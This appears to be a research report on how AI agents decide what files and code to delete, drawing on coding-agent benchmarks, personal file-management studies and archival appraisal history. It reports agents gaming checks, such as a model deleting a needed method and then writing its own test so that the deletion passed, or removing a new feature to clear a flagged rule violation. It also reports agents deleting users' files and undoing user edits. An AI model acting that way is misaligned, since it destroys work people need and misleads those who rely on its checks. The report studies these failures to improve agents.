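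In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well current agents find and remove obsolete code. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 popular Python projects and reinserted it into the latest versions, keeping 200 cases in which the obsolete code made at least one test file fail. GPT-6 Astra did best of the seven models, but it fully solved only 23% of the tasks. On average, it removed 76% of the lines it should have.

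The agents also removed code that the projects needed. In 113 of the tasks, some test files still passed at the start. The seven models made 791 attempts at these tasks, and in 115 (about 15%), a test file that had passed stopped passing. In one case, the model Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still used, then wrote its own test to check that the method was gone. Its test passed, but the project's test failed. An agent that removed `jan.sh` and then confirmed its absence would make the same mistake.

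Yuan and colleagues erased the projects' history and gave every file the same date so that the dates wouldn't reveal which files they had changed. The agents therefore had to rely on references and tests, and the results don't show whether an old date makes an agent more willing to delete. Running half the tasks with realistic dates would be an easy way to test this.

### Agents often keep what developers remove

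There is good evidence that agents delete too little. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared the bug fixes of five models with those of human developers. On 197 tasks that all five models had solved, the models left in place, on average per task, 28% to 35% of the lines the developer had deleted. They usually found the right file but often didn't remove the line. In 29% of all passing fixes, the model kept the code the developer had removed and added a condition to bypass it.

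Ordinary tests seldom penalize leaving dead code behind. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added checks that it had been removed to 34 tasks, the success rate of four newer models fell from 63% to 42%. Training on scored tasks may therefore penalize leftover dead code as little as it penalizes deleting stray files.

The same researchers also built a benchmark of 200 tasks that consist only of deletion. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 79%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose users lost home folders in July, scored 74%, and more than half of its failures came from deleting too much. In a small experiment, training a model on extra examples of deletion reduced its incomplete deletions from 80% to 67% of tasks but raised its excessive deletions from 11% to 17%. Training agents to remove more dead code may therefore also lead to more wrong deletions.

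Studies of GitHub give mixed results on whether AI agents delete more code than humans do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that human pull requests remove more code than agents' do, with a medium-sized difference. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that AI-assisted commits delete more than human ones, and that deletions of thousands of lines are 36% more frequent among them. It also found that the largest additions were almost twice as frequent in AI-assisted commits, so these commits are larger in general. The two studies count different things, since a developer may use an agent for part of a commit without letting it open a pull request.

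The company GitClear analysed 623 million code changes and found that edits removing or updating code more than a year old fell by 74% after 2023, according to Ebrahimi and colleagues. LeadDev reports that the study also found programmers reuse less existing code than before, and that GitClear's chief executive complains that AI creates a new package for every request. But AI-assisted commits make up only a quarter of the total, so agents are unlikely to be the only cause of the fall.

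### What reviewers reject

Reviewers reject many of the agents' changes, though the rate varies a lot. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that reviewers rejected 46% of the bug fixes it studied. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that reviewers accepted 84% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, compared with 91% of human ones. Rejection is often a poor measure of code quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by hand and could attribute only 36% to a visible failure by the agent.

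These rates apply to whole pull requests, so they don't show how often reviewers object to a deletion. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs faster, suggests that reviewers like deletions. Deleted lines made up 26% of the accepted changes and 15% of the rejected ones. Reviewers also delete "a notable portion" of AI-generated code before accepting the rest, according to Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues in *What to Cut?* (2026).

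Deletions that programmers accept and later reverse would be a more direct sign of mistakes, but *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that programmers also revert changes for other reasons, such as a redesign. Reviewers and version control give a project two chances to save a file that an agent wrongly deletes, but most home folders have neither safeguard.

### Deleting what is in the way

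Agents do delete some things readily. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests and asked agents to review the changes and fix any problems. In 44 of 125 runs, Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of three models, got rid of the violation by removing the new feature, usually deleting or emptying a file the pull request had just added. The medium-sized model did so in 31 runs and the smallest in 13. Wynter's company sells a checker that points out violations and warns the agent if it deletes a new file. Fable 5.1 removed no features when it used the full checker, but removed them in 17 runs when the checker's deletion warning was switched off.

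The deleted files were new, like the user edits that OpenAI's Codex models tended to undo. However, Wynter counted only the loss of newly added material, so the study can't show whether agents would have been more or less likely to delete old files.

Agents also seem to clean up their own leftovers reliably. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) traced 3,987 pieces of unnecessary code in agents' successful fixes and found that only 154 came from debugging. Temporary scripts and debugging messages almost never remained. This cleanup is useful as long as the agent correctly identifies which files are its own, which it failed to do in many of the reported incidents.

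### From writing typical text to deleting unusual files

*Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) comes closest to testing whether agents act against unusual material. Gyevnár and DeDeo replayed the histories of nine projects in which people write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. At each point, they gave an agent the project as it stood, told it to take the next step, and compared the result with what people had done. They also used a separate language model to measure how improbable, and therefore how surprising, each piece of text was.

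All three agents were more likely than people to edit proofs with surprising text, and their edits made that text more ordinary. Human edits left the average surprise almost unchanged. Many of the surprising proofs contained Lean's marker for a gap in the proof, which gave the agents an obvious reason to work on them, but the agents also made the text more ordinary in proofs without the marker.

Yet the agents rarely removed anything. People removed 0.41% of the definitions in the projects, compared with 0.05% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.03% for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 0.01% for GPT-5.2. The agents rewrote unusual text when they encountered it.

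Agents in ordinary software projects also spend much of their effort making code more regular. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Refactoring* that agents explicitly set out to refactor code, which means reorganizing it without changing what it does, in 26% of their commits to Java projects. The most common single operation was renaming a variable. Small edits of this kind made up 27.6% of the agents' refactoring, slightly more than the 24.4% for people.

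Rewriting can also do damage in a home folder. If an agent corrected the file name `CHOIR invoyces!!.txt`, a script that looks for the old name would stop working, though the owner would still have the invoices.

The low removal rates in the Lean projects may not apply to a clean-up, because nobody had asked those agents for one. When Yuan and colleagues told three models to repair a project without mentioning clean-up, the share of obsolete lines that GPT-6.1 Sol removed fell from 70% to 37%, and the other two models' shares fell by more than half. An agent told to clean up would presumably delete much more than the agents in the Lean study, but these results don't show whether it would choose the most surprising files.

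A strong typicality bias also doesn't imply that a model will misjudge which files to delete. The bias concerns how likely a model is to write a certain name or text, whereas a sensible deletion depends on how likely somebody is to need the file, given its name and contents. These probabilities can easily differ. For example, `node_modules` is a very typical name for a disposable folder. Hardly anyone has a folder called `letters97`, but most people who do would probably want to keep it.

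For typicality bias to cause the deletions the hypothesis predicts, a model would have to treat files it would be unlikely to write as less likely to be needed. None of these studies measures whether models do this. The matched-file experiment could measure it if researchers also recorded how predictable each file's text is to an open model, then checked whether agents delete the less predictable files more often when the evidence of need is the same.

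## Why a file's worth to its owner is hard to see

An agent with no bias against unusual files would still have to work out which ones the owner needs. Researchers in personal information management, the study of how people keep, organise and find their own information, have long argued that only part of a file's worth can be seen from the file itself. If they are right, agents will wrongly delete some files because they lack information, however well developers train them.

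### Importance depends on the owner

Bergman, Beyth-Marom and Nachmias (2003), in *The User-Subjective Approach to Personal Information Management Systems*, contrast personal collections with those that serve many people. A librarian has to describe a book by attributes that any reader can use, such as its author and subject. A personal collection has a single user, who can organise it by attributes that mean nothing to anyone else. The user-subjective approach consists of three principles for designing software around such attributes:

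- Software should keep everything on one personal topic together, whatever its format. A bookmark about a set of caves might belong with a trip to France for one person and with a geology course for another.
- It should make items more or less prominent according to how important the owner finds them, since what is "priceless to one person can be worthless to another".
- It should show an item in the context in which the owner last used it. That context includes the other files the owner was using, what they were thinking and what they planned to do next.

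These principles are about finding files, but they also suggest what a stranger would miss when deciding whether to delete one. Bergman and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which Barbara Kwasnik asked eight faculty members to describe how they organised the documents in their offices. Of the attributes they mentioned, 30% belonged to the document itself, such as its author, form or title, and 70% concerned their dealings with it, such as the situation in which they used it. The sample was tiny, and the percentages count what people mentioned, not how much of a file's worth is invisible. But an agent that reads only the file misses the kind of information these people mentioned most.

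People don't share a system for naming and organizing files. *Searching Personal Collections* (Bendersky, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1994 study of 15 Macintosh users in which no two had the same conventions for naming files or arranging folders. It also notes that a web search engine can learn which pages are useful from many people's clicks, whereas usually only the owner opens a personal file. So although millions of projects provide evidence that `node_modules` is replaceable, there is no similar evidence about `letters97`.

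Some of the missing context may still be elsewhere on the computer. In the example folder, an agent could look for it in these places:

| Item | What the owner knows | Where an agent might find out |
|---|---|---|
| `notes.bak` | There is no other copy | A search of the disk and any backups for the same text |
| `taxes_old_FINAL2.xlsx` | The tax office has this version | The sent email with the spreadsheet attached |
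| `jan.sh` | The choir needs its invoices every January | The scheduler entry, and last January's invoices |
| `100CANON` | Which pictures matter, and to whom | Perhaps an album or a message that includes some of them |
| `letters97` | Who Margaret was | Perhaps an address book, or the letters themselves |

The search works well for the tax return and the script, whose worth depends on facts the computer has recorded, but less well for the photographs and letters. An agent could establish that the letters are unique and that Margaret was the owner's sister and still not know whether the owner would miss them.

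### Files that nobody has looked at

An owner who has kept a folder since 1997 may not value it, because people keep many files without ever deciding to. Dinneen and Julien distinguish files that people actively store from those they keep passively, by not deleting them. An owner who moved everything to a new computer every five years would have copied `letters97` about five times, possibly without ever opening it.

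Bergman and colleagues explain this with what they call the "deletion paradox". Unwanted files take up attention when people look for something else, but identifying them takes attention too. People therefore put off reviewing their files, often until a crisis such as a disk failure forces them to.

A field study, *The Long Term Fate of Our Digital Belongings* (2007), found that people responded to cheaper storage by postponing decisions and not judging what their files were worth. One participant had almost 13,000 emails in a file with no backup. Another thought that losing 11,230 emails probably wouldn't matter much. Marshall (2008), in *Rethinking Personal Digital Archiving, Part 1*, concludes that "benign neglect and lots of copies" is the best strategy people can hope for at present. An agent that deletes a neglected file may remove the only copy, which would defeat this strategy.

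People also forget what they have. In a 2018 survey, 100 users of Dropbox and Google Drive were each shown ten files from their own accounts, and they had forgotten that half of the files were there. But Bendersky and colleagues write that people typically know about most of the items in their collections. The claims may differ because research on search starts with things people remember well enough to look for.

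A file's age and the fact that it still exists are weak evidence of whether anyone wants it. Signs of effort are probably better evidence. *The Long Term Fate of Our Digital Belongings* lists three things that make an item valuable: the labour and creativity that went into it, its emotional impact, and how hard it would be to replace. An agent can recognize the labour in three years of notes and check for other copies, but it can only guess at the emotional impact.

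### Hoarders and minimalists

Owners also differ in how much they want to keep. In 2018 Vitale, Janzen and McGrenere described a spectrum from "hoarding" to "minimalism", based on interviews with 23 people. According to Dinneen and Julien, the hoarders feared lacking data at a crucial moment, while the minimalists tried to avoid information overload.

In *Deletion Considered Harmful* (Englefield and Beale, 2025), 51 people rated their own habits in managing the digital material they used every day. The researchers converted these nine-point ratings to scores from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.875 for filing things in named categories and 0.25 for deleting things that had lost their value. This fits earlier work the researchers cite, including Whittaker and Hirschberg's 2001 study of paper archives, in which people were reluctant to throw things out and selective about what they discarded.

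The answers varied widely around the median. Englefield and Beale grouped them into nine strategies. The most common, with 22% of the answers, combined almost perfect filing with a deletion score of 0.09, while another, with 4%, combined hardly any filing with a deletion score of 0.81. An agent therefore can't infer that the owner of a tidy folder likes to delete things, or that the owner of a messy one wants to keep everything.

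Englefield and Beale go further and conclude that deletion makes things harder to find. Participants reported that they could usually find items in current use in 88% of the answers that reported little deletion, compared with 78% of those that reported more. Deletion was only weakly correlated with success or satisfaction, with correlations from −0.14 to −0.22. The published significance levels imply about 300 answers, so the analysis apparently treats several answers from each participant as if they came from different people. With one answer from each of 51 people, correlations this small could easily be due to chance. It is also possible that people who can't find things start deleting out of frustration. The study is good evidence that people delete little, but much weaker evidence that deletion harms them.

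People also disagree about automatic help. In *Keeping and Discarding Personal Data*, Vitale, Odom and McGrenere (2019) showed 16 people videos of five imagined tools, including a recommender that learned which files to suggest for deletion and a folder with an expiry date. Some participants wanted to make every decision themselves, while others welcomed more automation. An agent that acted the same way for all of them would probably annoy some, even if it judged files very well.

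### Predicting what owners would delete

The most direct evidence on what an agent could learn comes from *Helping Users Automatically Find and Manage Sensitive, Expendable Files in Cloud Storage* (Khan, Tran and colleagues, 2021), in which researchers trained software to predict owners' choices. They first interviewed 17 people about what made a file useful or sensitive, then showed 108 Google Drive and Dropbox users files from their own accounts.

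The first 75 participants each saw 25 files, chosen to include documents, media, other file types, and files with words such as "passport" or "tax" in their names. The other 33 each saw the 25 documents and 25 images that a preliminary classifier rated most likely to be sensitive. For every file, the owner rated whether it was worth keeping and whether it would be risky for someone else to see it. The owner also chose whether to keep it as it was, delete it, or protect it with extra security. This produced 3,525 labelled files.

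Owners considered 62% of the files worth keeping. In the first group, the figure was 67% for media files, 61% for documents and 51% for other types. An agent that expects a file of a less common type to be less valuable would be right on average, at least for these people. But it would be wrong to treat such files as junk, because owners wanted to keep about half of them.

Khan and colleagues used the second group's files to train a classifier called Aletheia. Its inputs included each file's size, type, date of last change and sharing status, along with data about its contents. For documents, the content data included selected keywords and a numerical summary of the words' meanings. For images, it included labels from Google's image-recognition service.

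The researchers had Aletheia rank files from most to least likely to be unwanted, and compared the result with simpler rankings. They scored each ranking by its precision (the share of selected files that were unwanted), averaged over lists of different lengths. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the share of unwanted files in the set.

| | Random order (approximate) | Best simple rule | Aletheia |
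|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.44 | 0.65, from age and file type | 0.82 |
| Images | 0.34 | 0.35, from age | 0.71 |

Here "age" means the time since a file was last changed. Combined with file type, it was a fairly useful guide to unwanted documents but hardly better than chance for images. An agent that deleted the oldest pictures first would do about as well as one that picked them at random, and the photos in `100CANON` would be at about the same risk from both.

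For both documents and images, the features that helped most included who had last changed the file and whether the participant was its owner, an editor or only a viewer. The user-subjective approach would predict this, since both features describe the person's relationship to the file. Cloud services record this information, but on a home computer nearly every file belongs to the same account, so an agent there would have less of it to use. Words about finance helped with both kinds of file, and words about medicine helped with images.

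### How many wanted files a classifier would delete

Aletheia correctly predicted whether the owner would choose to keep, delete or protect a file in 79% of cases. Always guessing "keep" would have been right in 53%. Predicting the choice directly from the file's features was right in 69%, and first predicting how useful and sensitive the owner would find the file raised this to 79%.

An accuracy of 79% sounds respectable, but the errors matter more if software acts on the predictions. Suppose that it deletes everything Aletheia marks for deletion from 1,000 files like those in the study:

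| What the owner wants | Files | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 400 | 300 |
| Keep | 520 | 47 |
| Protect | 80 | 6 |

About 15% of the deletions would be mistakes, and the owner would lose roughly one in eleven of the files they wanted. Performance on a new person's files could be worse. Two of the most informative features for the final decision were account size and space used, which are the same for all of one person's files, so they may have helped partly by identifying participants who deleted a lot.

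Software would still make some errors even if it knew exactly whether an owner found a file useful or sensitive. When the researchers gave a classifier the owners' own answers to those two questions, it still got 10% of the decisions wrong. Owners chose to keep some files they had called not worth keeping, and to delete some they had called useful.

Other systems had similar results. *Towards Self-organizing Personal Knowledge Assistants in Evolving Corporate Memories* (2023) describes software that chose photographs to preserve. It selected 72% of people's photographs on average, and eight of ten participants agreed with between 87% and 96% of its decisions. At the average agreement of 91%, the software would make 27 wrong decisions in a folder of 300 photographs, though some of these would be decisions to keep a picture that nobody wanted.

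*KondoCloud* (2021) describes a program that watches for the owner moving or deleting a file, then suggests doing the same with similar ones. Its classifiers scored at least 0.72 on a measure that penalizes both missed files and false alarms. The approach is sensible because a few of the owner's decisions can supply information that the files don't contain. It is less helpful for files that resemble nothing else in the collection.

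No published study appears to have repeated these tests with a current language model. It would presumably do better than Aletheia on documents, because it can read a letter properly instead of relying on keywords and an average of word meanings. It could also search the owner's email for the tax return. It is unclear how much better it would do on photographs and letters, since the difficulty there is mostly missing information.

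Researchers could measure this by testing a model on the same labelled files under three conditions: the file alone, the file plus access to the rest of the computer, and both of these plus twenty of the owner's earlier decisions. If accuracy rose mainly in the last condition, the model would have needed to know more about the owner. If accuracy was already high with the file alone, the user-subjective approach would be less of an obstacle for agents than it seems. They should report results for unusual files separately, because a good average could hide poor judgement about these few files.

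### When owners change their minds

An agent could avoid much of this by asking, but owners sometimes change their answers. About eight months after the main study, Khan and colleagues went back to 16 participants and showed each of them ten files that they had earlier wanted to delete or protect. Participants still wanted to delete 86% of the files they had marked for deletion, but they now wanted to keep or protect the other 14%, about 19 files.

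When owners changed their decisions, they usually said that the file might be useful after all. They mentioned sentimental value for 37% of the changed decisions. One participant wrote that seeing a photograph again "brings back good memories". People interviewed for *If I press delete, it's gone* (Murillo, Kramm and colleagues, 2018) likewise said that seemingly worthless data can become useful again.

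The true rate of second thoughts may be higher than 14%, because the participants could see their earlier answers and may have wanted to be consistent. They had also looked at each file before deciding, whereas an owner approving an agent's deletions may see only the file names.

Participants also changed their minds in the other direction, and now wanted to delete 42% of the files they had once wanted to protect. An owner who changes their mind can delete a kept file at any time, but can't recover one that has been permanently deleted.

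### What people want to be rid of

People do want to delete some of their files. In the 2018 survey, 83% of participants wanted to delete at least one of the ten files they saw. In the 2021 study, owners wanted to delete more than 90% of the files they considered not worth keeping. Chris Kanich, who worked on both studies, had expected people to be "digital packrats", according to UIC Engineering's *Clearing the Cloud*. But many were ambivalent about their files, and the most common reason for removing them was to free up space.

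Keeping unwanted files also has drawbacks. About 4% of the files in the 2021 study were both sensitive and not worth keeping, so they exposed their owners to some risk in a data breach for no benefit. Vitale, Odom and McGrenere cite several studies in which people felt stressed by the amount of data they had accumulated. Englefield and Beale quote someone who listed organizing the computer as a resolution alongside giving up drinking and smoking.

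Some people have a more serious problem, which researchers call "digital hoarding". They accumulate files and are unable or unwilling to discard them, to the point where the collection causes difficulties. In their master's thesis, *An Exploration of Digital Hoarding Behavior*, Zidariu and Dobre note that digital hoarding has received little clinical attention even though some people struggle with it. An agent that agreed to keep every file might make their hoarding worse.

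Tech Policy Press' *A Case Against Forever* argues that forgotten data rarely benefits the person who stored it, and that online services should delete it after a period of inactivity. The argument is strongest for data on a company's servers, where the company may profit from keeping it. On a home computer, the same rule could delete `letters97` and `100CANON`, and might delete `jan.sh` a few weeks before the choir needed it.

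Many people want help deleting things because they don't manage it by themselves. Ramokapane, Rashid and Such (2017) interviewed 26 cloud users about why they wanted to delete data and what stopped them. The paper's title quotes one of them, "I feel stupid I can't delete". Khan and colleagues followed up with 16 people eight months after their first study, and only one had deleted any of the unwanted files.

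An agent that never deleted anything would leave all 400 unwanted files in the example of 1,000. Khan and colleagues recommend that software suggest deletions and ask the owner to confirm them. Cloudsweeper, a tool that uses Aletheia, shows its predictions for a file and lets the owner say whether to save or delete it. Saying "delete" doesn't delete the file, so old letters are safe, but the owner still has to delete the unwanted files.

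## What archives learned from deciding what to discard

Archivists regularly decide whether to keep or destroy records that other people wrote, often when the writers are no longer around to explain them. They call this appraisal, and they have argued about it for roughly a century, starting with who should do the choosing.

### Who should choose, and by what criteria

Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist who published an influential manual in 1922, thought archivists shouldn't choose which records to discard. He believed records are trustworthy evidence because an office produces them as a by-product of its work, without thinking of historians, and that an archivist who picks out the interesting ones interferes with that evidence. He therefore wanted the office that created the records to decide what to destroy, and the archivist to look after the rest. Jenkinson realized that officials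 might destroy too much or too little, or might start writing for posterity, but he never found a satisfactory answer.

Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives faced far more paper than any archive could store, and gave archivists criteria for choosing what to keep. Records have primary value for the office that created them, and some also have secondary value for other people later. *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (Schellenberg, 1956) divides secondary value into two kinds. Evidential value comes from what a record reveals about how its creator was organized and worked. Informational value comes from what the record contains about the people, things and conditions its creator dealt with. Schellenberg thought an accountable government should keep some evidence of how it functioned, even if nobody could foresee a use for it.

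In the example folder, `jan.sh` has primary value because the choir will need it in January. The tax spreadsheet has some too, and it is also evidence of what the owner declared. The letters from 1997 may have no primary value left, so any value they still have is secondary. The clues that programmers use to recognize dead code, such as recent runs and mentions in other files, concern only primary value. An agent could correctly conclude that nobody has opened `letters97` in decades and still not know whether the letters have the secondary value for which archives keep old letters.

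Schellenberg didn't expect the criteria to replace judgement, and warned that standards of appraisal "can never be made precise". An agent that followed Jenkinson would leave every deletion to the owner. This approach suits a home folder better than it suited governments, because the owner is usually available and knows things the files don't contain. But people seldom get round to deleting files, so the agent would have little to do.

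Both men were thinking mainly of government records. Hobbs (2001), in *The Character of Personal Archives*, objected that debates about appraisal still centred on such records and neglected personal papers. An archivist who applies the same methods to one person's papers will see that person mainly in social roles, such as taxpayer or choir treasurer. Hobbs argued that personal papers also express a person's character and inner struggles, and that individuals document their lives in patterns of their own.

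By that standard, the spelling in `CHOIR invoyces!!.txt` is part of what makes the file worth keeping. An angry letter that the owner wrote and never sent doesn't prove any transaction, but a grandchild might learn more from it than from ten years of tax returns. Most people's folders will never enter an archive, so this kind of value will usually matter only to the owner and the family.

### Order as evidence

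Archivists also try to preserve the order in which they find records. *Automatic Classification of Records and Archives as Data* (Watanabe and de Sousa, 2026) explains this principle of original order, which comes from European archives. The creator's arrangement shows how they worked and which documents belonged together, so archivists keep it even if another arrangement would be easier to use.

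An agent can destroy this evidence without deleting anything. Suppose the tax spreadsheet shares a folder with forty photographed receipts and a letter from an accountant. An agent that tidies the computer by file type would move them to "Spreadsheets", "Pictures" and "Documents". Every file survives, so the agent would get a perfect score on a test that counts deletions. But the receipts, with names like `IMG_2207.JPG`, are now mixed in with thousands of holiday pictures, and if the tax office asks about a figure, the owner has to find them one by one. Saving a list of the old locations before moving anything would prevent most of the harm.

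Original order matters less when the files had little order to begin with. A Downloads folder, for example, mostly reflects when the browser saved each file, which the file dates already record. But a deliberate arrangement by someone with odd habits may look just as accidental to an agent.

### A converted copy and its original

An agent could try to help with `letters97` by converting the letters from Ami Pro to PDF and then deleting the originals. Archives that convert files from obsolete formats usually keep the originals too. A converter may silently drop a margin note, a drawing or a record of earlier changes, and nobody can check for this without the original. Better software may later recover more, but only if the originals still exist. Keeping them takes little space, since two hundred letters of 20 KB each take up 4 MB, about as much as one photograph.

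NASA lost the higher-quality original recording of its most famous broadcast after deciding that a converted copy was enough. According to NASA's *The Apollo 11 Telemetry Data Recordings*, the camera on the Moon in July 1969 sent 10 frames a second with 320 lines each, while American television used 30 frames and 525 lines. Three tracking stations converted the signal for broadcast and recorded the raw version on one-inch tape as a backup. The conversion badly blurred the picture, so engineers at the stations, who had special monitors, saw a much clearer Moon landing than the public did.

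Staff at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center reviewed the backup tapes after some months, found that the Apollo program no longer needed the data, and sent the tapes to storage. *The Apollo 11 Telemetry Data Recordings* (2009, SpaceRef's copy) concludes that Goddard later recalled them, reused some during a tape shortage in the early 1980s, and got rid of others to save money. The team that searched for the tapes concluded that everyone had followed the procedures for storing them.

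In Schellenberg's terms, the reviewers were right about primary value. The live broadcast had worked, so the backup was no longer needed. It became more valuable later, when digital technology could turn the raw signal into high-quality video and Polaroid photographs of the stations' monitors surfaced, which proved how much better the original picture had been. By then the team could only restore the best surviving copies of the broadcast version.

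The search also shows how much descriptions and order matter. Goddard's paperwork described boxes of letters and reports in detail, but listed many tapes only as "magnetic tapes", with no mission or content. The searchers had to narrow down tens of thousands of boxes by size, because the 14-inch reels didn't fit a standard box. Each remaining shipment contained material from a single mission or experiment, so they could check it by sampling a few boxes. NASA notes that the search would have been far harder if someone had mixed the shipments.

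A retired engineer in Canberra kept a tape in a garage for 36 years, believing it was a copy of the moonwalk recording. NASA played it in 2004 on the last machine in the world that could, and found chatter and simulation data from 1967. Owners can misjudge their own material, and an old format is little use without a machine that can read it.

### Programmes of "no further interest"

The BBC wiped programmes on a much larger scale. According to the National Science and Media Museum's *Unravelling the mystery of lost television*, it deleted an estimated 60–70% of its output from the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s. Videotape cost up to £2,000 a reel in today's money, and engineers could record over it until it wore out. The BBC had no duty to keep an archive until its 1981 charter.

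The BBC wiped recordings partly because an agreement limited how many times, and for how long, it could repeat a programme, which made old recordings seem almost useless. The BBC's *Wiped, Missing and Lost* adds that colour television made black-and-white programmes less attractive, and that the rights to older programmes could be expensive or hard to clear. Mental Floss' *Wipe Out When BBC Kept Erasing Its Own History* describes reams of paperwork that marked programmes for destruction with the words "no further interest".

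Whether a recording survived depended a lot on its medium. According to BFI's *The lost Play for Todays we’ll never see*, about 30 plays from the BBC's drama series *Play for Today* are lost, and all of them were on videotape. Film, unlike videotape, couldn't be reused, so there was less to gain from destroying it.

According to *Missing, Believed Wiped*, on the fan site Television Heaven, home video made broadcasters realize that people would pay for old programmes. They stopped wiping them and looked for copies, often at foreign stations that had bought the programmes years before. According to DoctorWho.tv's *Why are some Doctor Who episodes missing?*, the BBC was missing 137 episodes of *Doctor Who* in 1981, and recovered copies had reduced the number to 97 by 2013.

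University of Warwick's *Doctor Who missing episodes* describes a change in how television programmes survived. Before videotape, a programme survived only if somebody chose to record it. Once the BBC was recording on reusable tape, somebody had to choose to save the recording from being wiped, and people rarely did. Home computers, by contrast, have so far kept files until someone removes them. An agent with a standing instruction to keep a computer tidy would reverse this, and the owner would have to ask it to keep every old folder worth saving.

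The personal pages on GeoCities, a free web service, are closer to the material in a home folder. Millions of people had built pages there by October 2009, when Yahoo, its owner, closed it. The service was well past its peak, and Yahoo closed it for business reasons. Page owners had about six months to copy their work, but many had forgotten about it. A volunteer group called Archive Team copied as much as it could before the shutdown and published the collection a year later. The pages looked amateurish and dated in 2009, but historians now study them to learn how ordinary people used the early web.

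The comparison with home computers is imperfect because NASA and the BBC needed the storage they gained by erasing each tape, while few people need the 4 MB that an agent would free by deleting old letters.

### Software that sorts records

Archives now hold more digital files than people can review, so several have tested whether software can help. Most public archives work from a retention schedule, which lists classes of records and gives a rule for each, such as "destroy after seven years" or "transfer to the national archives". In the trials, the software usually has to put each record in the right class.

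State Archives NSW's *Case Study* (2018) reports on a pilot in New South Wales, Australia, that used free software and about a hundred lines of code. A government department had handed over 42,653 files. The archivists set aside more than half of them, including duplicates and private files. Of the rest, they selected the 12,369 that people had already marked for permanent keeping, then narrowed those to the 8,784 from which a program could easily extract text. The software learned from three quarters of these files and sorted the remaining quarter into 23 classes. The better of two methods, a small neural network, got 84% right.

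That is a decent score, but the software never had to decide whether to keep anything, which is the hardest question. `letters97` would have been excluded from the test both because it was private and because the program couldn't read its format.

The archive's second pilot used a larger collection from another department. NSW State Archives' *Case Study* (2018) reports that the first runs had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.97. F1 is a measure that penalizes both missed files and false alarms. The team found these scores suspicious and discovered that a single class contained 62,988 of the files. Without that class, the score was 0.62. It rose to 0.70 when the team also left out classes with fewer than 200 files, which had too few examples for the software to learn from. A good average can therefore come almost entirely from common records.

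Watanabe and de Sousa compared 24 such experiments from 2001 to 2023, including the first of these pilots. The reported accuracies range from 60% to 100%, but the tasks were very different. Software that identified the format of emails, which has little to do with their worth, reached 100%. An attempt to model how archivists reason about a document's connections to others reached 60%, and it was tested on only 214 emails. Watanabe and de Sousa criticize most of the software for classifying each record in isolation, which ignores the relationships that give records their meaning. None of the 24 experiments met their standard for accountability, which requires among other things that people can trace and audit the decisions. They judged this from the published articles, so some projects may have done more than they reported.

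*Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?* (Watkins and Twist, 2026) describes an attempt by New Zealand's national museum to match 32,000 records with its retention schedules. Simple word matching failed because the records and schedules used different vocabularies. "Donation", for instance, could mean a gift of money or a new object for the collection. The museum then gave an OpenAI language model the schedules and a short description of each record. At first the model confidently chose classes that did not exist or merged the definitions of several. A simpler layout for the schedules, hints from a keyword search and an automatic check for invented classes raised the success rate to about 75%.

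The model classified 1,000 records in three and a half hours for about NZ$12, but the museum decided not to use it. At 75% accuracy, about 8,000 of the 32,000 records would end up in the wrong class. The museum would keep a record classed under research but send a similar-looking one classed under the history of the agency to the national archives. Watkins and Twist thought that choosing between these classes required knowledge of how curators, researchers and other institutions would use the records, which the model lacked. The model was given only descriptions, so a system that could read the records might do better, but it would still need information about the museum's relationships from another source.

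### Destroying records on purpose

Stories like those of the BBC and Apollo are a poor guide to how often destruction goes wrong, because people rarely write about discarded material that nobody missed. Archivists generally accept that they have to destroy a great deal. In the first New South Wales collection, people marked only 29% of the files to be kept permanently.

The UK's Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, has gone beyond trials and used software to choose files for destruction. The department's *Automated Digital Document Review*, published in 2024, describes a system that uses written rules because there were too few labelled examples for machine learning. The system uses a list of weighted words and phrases to mark some files as probably valuable and others as "redundant, outdated or trivial". By early 2024 the department had used it on 5.1 million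 old files. In the first round of deletions, in July 2022, the department permanently destroyed 1,663,180 files.

The rules contain an explicit version of the prior that this report's hypothesis attributes to agents. Some file types, including PDF documents and JPEG images, are "default retain". Others are "default delete", including `ico`, `sql` and `wp` (presumably WordPerfect, an old word processor). If the software can't read a default-retain file, it recommends deletion only if the name or path contains a term that suggests rubbish and none that suggests value. It recommends deleting an unreadable default-delete file unless the name or path contains a term that suggests value and none that suggests rubbish. Under these rules, `IMG_0412.JPG` would stay. `MARGARET.SAM` would probably be deleted if Ami Pro were on the same list as `wp`, because a sister's first name is unlikely to be among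 the words that civil servants use in important documents.

The Cabinet Office has evidence for treating the types differently, since experience and sampling suggested that at least 15% of default-retain files were valuable, compared with 1% or less of the others. A model that applies expectations learned from software repositories to a family's computer has no such figures for that family's files.

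Software that relies on a measured prior can still lose valuable files. The department allows the software to wrongly mark no more than 1% of the reviewed files for destruction. If valuable files make up less than 1% of the default-delete types, software could delete every file of those types, including the valuable ones, and still meet the limit. The pilot suggested an error rate below 0.6%, better than the roughly 1% for human reviewers, but 0.6% of 5.1 million files is still about 30,000. For a collection this size, the department considers a random sample of 1,000 files sufficient for testing. Six errors in such a sample would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 1.3%, so the test can't reliably confirm that the software is within the limit.

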